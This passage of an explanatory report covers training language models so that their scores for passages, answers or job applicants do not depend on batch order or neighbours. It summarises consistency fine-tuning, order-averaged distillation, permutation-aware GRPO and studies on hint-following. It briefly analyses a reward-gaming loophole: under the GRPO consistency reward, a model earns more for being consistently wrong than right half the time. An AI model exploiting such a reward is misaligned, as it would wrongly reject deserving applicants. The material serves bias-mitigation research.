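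The five models whose selected sets overlapped by only 0.66 to 0.84 after reordering were differently trained versions of Qwen3-4B. Each selected the passages that scored above a fixed threshold, and their ranking quality differed by at most 0.010 on a 0–1 scale. The overlap is the number of passages in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If the sets are the same size, an overlap of 0.66 means that about a fifth of the passages changed, and 0.84 about a tenth.

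The most stable version came from order-consistency fine-tuning, which minimises

L = mean (s₁ − y)² + λ · mean [ (1/N) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)² ]

Here sᵢ is a passage's score in the i-th of N orders, s̄ is its average score, y is a target score, and the means cover all passages in the batch. The first term keeps the scores accurate, and the second is λ times the variance in a passage's scores between orders. Frohmann and colleagues used two orders.

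Suppose a passage scores 0.62 in one order and 0.48 in the other. The average is 0.55 and each score is 0.07 from it, so the variance is 0.07² = 0.0049. With λ at 5, the value used for search passages, the penalty is 0.0245. If the target is 0.60, the first term is (0.62 − 0.60)² = 0.0004. Nearly all of the loss comes from the disagreement, so training would mainly pull the two scores together.

Without the first term, a model could reduce the loss to zero by giving every passage a score of 0.55, which would make its scores independent of order but useless for judging relevance. The method needs no human grades because the targets came from the untrained model, which scored each batch once.

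Order-averaged distillation instead reduces order effects in the training targets. The untrained model scores each batch in ten orders, and the new model learns to reproduce the average scores. Producing the targets therefore takes ten times as many scoring runs, and the training doesn't directly penalise the new model when its scores change with the order. Another version trained on two shuffled orders with the same target for both, but also without that penalty.

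The table compares these methods on three tasks. In the second task, another model uses the five highest-scoring passages to answer a question. In the third, the scorer picks the best and worst of four to eight chatbot answers, and developers use these picks as training data for other models.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Overlap of retained passages | Answers changed by reordering | Best–worst pairs changed by reordering |
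|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.44 | 22.1% | 87.7% |
| Trained on one order | 0.66 | 17.7% | 86.9% |
| Order-averaged targets | 0.74 | 14.9% | 72.4% |
| Two orders, no penalty | 0.76 | 16.2% | 70.7% |
| Two orders, with penalty | 0.84 | 12.5% | 66.1% |

The penalty gave the most stable decisions on every task without reducing ranking quality. Its rankings were more stable than those from order-averaged targets in all 12 base models tested. On 15 of 16 public test collections, the penalty with 1,000 training queries was more stable than order-averaged distillation with 30,000. Even so, shuffling alone accounted for about two-thirds of the improvement in ranking stability over training on one order.

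Even after training, the best version in the last column still picked a different pair in two-thirds of comparisons. One reason is that the penalty is large for large disagreements but almost zero for small ones. If a passage scores 0.56 in one order and 0.54 in another, the difference adds only 5 × 0.0001 = 0.0005 to the loss, but with a threshold of 0.55, the passage passes in the first order and fails in the second. Training can therefore make order matter less, but it can't guarantee a person the same decision in every order, whereas a complete attention mask can, apart from rounding.

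### When the neighbours change too

During training, both orders of a batch contained the same 20 passages. The main test on search passages was harder because the researchers shuffled 100 candidates before dividing them into five prompts, which gave most passages new neighbours. The overlap of 0.84 was therefore measured across new batches as well as new orders.

Frohmann and colleagues also tested a much smaller change, in which they removed one of the 100 candidates, added the next search result at the end, and kept the rest in the same order. This changed the top ten in 75% of cases for the untrained model, 65% after training on one order, 52% with order-averaged targets and 36% with the penalty. Training against order effects therefore also helps when a neighbour is replaced, although a single replacement still often changed the result.

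The benefit didn't extend to renaming the labels on the passages, which still changed the scores, though adding a separate penalty for that reduced the effect. The penalty also didn't bring batched scores back to the scores that passages get alone. The typical gap was 0.52 standard deviations in the untrained model and 0.23 with the penalty, but shuffling the orders without the penalty reduced it almost as much, to 0.25. If the same gap applied to nursing scores with a standard deviation of 3 points, G's average score in batches would typically differ from her score alone by about 0.7 points.

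The form the model fills in also limits what these results show about chatbots. Every slot contained the same placeholder grade, so the model never saw its own earlier grades. A chatbot that writes ten verdicts in a row sees its earlier ones, and Xie and Alanwar found that editing earlier verdicts changes later ones. Such a chatbot would probably also need training to resist that influence.

### Rewarding consistent decisions

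A developer can also use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several answers and learns to favour those that earn more reward. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, trained models to choose between options shown in different orders. Apart from small terms for length and format, the reward for each answer is

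r = r_correct + λ · r_consistent

Each part is +1 or −1. When there are two options, the model sees them in both orders, and r_consistent is +1 if it chooses the same option both times.

On MT-Bench, a benchmark of paired chatbot answers, Llama 3.1 8B originally made the same choice in both orders for 25% of pairs. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised this to 81%, and the new method raised it to 88%. On the harder JudgeBench, the figures were 35%, 56% and 58%. Most of the gain came from ordinary training on the task, and swapping the order of the answers still changed many decisions on difficult pairs.

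The formula also gives a higher average reward for being wrong in both orders than for being right in only one, whenever λ is above ½. With λ at its default of 1, a model that is wrong in both orders receives −1 + 1 = 0 each time. A model that is right in one order and wrong in the other receives 1 − 1 = 0 and −1 − 1 = −2, an average of −1. If G deserved a place on the shortlist, a model trained this way could receive more reward by rejecting her in every batch than by accepting her in half of them.

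A model still gets the highest reward for being right in both orders, and the trained models were more accurate than the untrained ones on all seven benchmarks. But a developer using this method to train a model for shortlisting should probably keep λ below ½.

### Useful information can lose its influence

*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compared four kinds of consistency training on two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. In every case, the training hint was a suggested answer placed before the question. The methods matched the model's output text, its internal activations, its attention patterns, or how often it gave the suggested answer.

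All four methods made the models follow wrong suggestions less, but they worked less well on five other kinds of hint. In Llama, Chua and colleagues' text-matching method barely affected those other hints. When the suggestion came at the end of the prompt, the methods that matched activations or attention removed less than a tenth of its influence. Training the text-matching method on hints in four positions made it work at the end too, but halved its benefit at the front in Llama.

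On questions that a model got wrong by itself, training also reduced the effect of a correct hint about as much as that of a wrong one. The researchers tried training targets that took into account whether the hint was right, but this mostly weakened the training's overall effect. If training for independence worked the same way, a model might learn to ignore the three neighbours whose headaches suggest that a fourth patient has carbon monoxide poisoning.

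That comparison may overstate the danger. The hints contained no evidence, so a model could tell right ones from wrong ones only if it already had some idea of the answer. The other patients' symptoms are evidence, and it might be easier for a model to learn when to use them.

Training a model to resist one bias may help it resist others. In *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026), Gupta, Zhang and Jin found that in three models, resetting just eight attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, reversed 69–92% of the answer changes caused by four kinds of hint. But nobody seems to have tested whether the other people in a batch affect verdicts through the same heads.

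Later training can undo some of the benefit. The same study found that the final reinforcement-learning stage increased the influence of hints in 12 of 13 comparisons. In the consistency-training experiment, further training on ordinary instructions also made every model follow hints more. Developers who train a model for independence should therefore retest it after each later round of training.

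### Training data for full independence

No published study seems to have trained a model to judge each person independently of the others in its context. The design below is therefore an inference from work on passages, hints and questions.

A developer first has to choose what the scores should agree with. One possibility is t, the score a person gets alone. If sᵢ is the score in the i-th of N batches, then

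(1/N) Σ (sᵢ − t)² = (1/N) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)² + (s̄ − t)²

Suppose G scores 15 and 13 in two batches and 16 when judged alone. The left side is (1 + 9)/2 = 5. On the right, the variance between batches is 1 and the squared gap between her batch average and her single score is 4. A penalty on only the variance reduces the 1 but not the 4, whereas training towards t reduces both.

However, the single-item score can be a poor target. In Frohmann and colleagues' experiments, models trained on scores for passages judged alone ranked passages worse than those trained on batched scores, by 0.010 to 0.029. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* also cites evidence that such training can worsen a model's existing misalignment. Similarly, if a model marks down awkward English when it judges an application alone, training towards that score would teach it to do so in every batch.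 Human marks are a better target where they exist and assessors have checked them. If the targets come from the model, the developer should generate new ones whenever the model changes, since *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) counts freshly generated data as an advantage of these methods.

Training batches should vary everything that might affect a verdict, including the neighbours, the file's position in the batch, the batch size and the earlier verdicts. Some neighbours should be deliberately strong or weak, because random batches tend to be alike. The files should be real or realistic and come from many kinds of decision, because a model that learned independence only from short search passages might not apply it to asylum claims.

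Some examples should require the model to use other people's files or compare people. The table gives pairs of prompts a developer could use for the nursing post.

| What changes between the two prompts | Target for G |
|---|---|
| A strong neighbour replaces a weak one | The same score |
| G moves from the first slot to the last | The same score |
| Earlier verdicts rise by two points, but the files stay the same | The same score |
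| B's referee adds that G is good at calming relatives | The score G gets alone with that sentence in her own file |
| The manager asks for a ranking, and J joins the pool | The same score, but a lower rank if J is better |
| The manager changes the requirements | A new score under the new requirements |

The nearest precedent for mixing examples in this way concerns a person's own race or gender. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differed only in that detail. The answers should match in 1,737 pairs, such as cooking instructions for a Black or a white user. They should differ in 379, such as lists of notable male or female filmmakers, and either approach is acceptable in the other 466. In one experiment, they trained a small model on general questions and the first two kinds of pairs, but applied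 the consistency objective only to the pairs whose answers should match.

Three AI judges found that the model treated matching pairs more alike than a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. Its answers to pairs that should differ stayed about as good as before, while ordinary training made them worse. But in a separate test of yes/no decisions, the gap between groups grew as much as under ordinary training. The variant that did best on matching pairs also got fewer questions right when the correct answer required treating groups differently. Mixed examples therefore seem to help a model learn when a difference matters, but not reliably.

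Demir and colleagues also found that the reward model, the separate model that scores answers during training, tended to give the same answer a higher score when the prompt described the person as white or male. In their most successful method, they therefore compared both answers under the same prompt. A reward model that read whole batches could likewise pass on its own contrast effects to the model in training, so it should receive only one person's file when it scores a verdict on that person.

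Before using such a model, a developer should test it on kinds of decision, labels and layouts that were not in the training data. The test should check that irrelevant neighbours no longer change G's score and that the referee's sentence about her still does. If it checks only the first, a model that has learned to ignore everything in the other files could pass.
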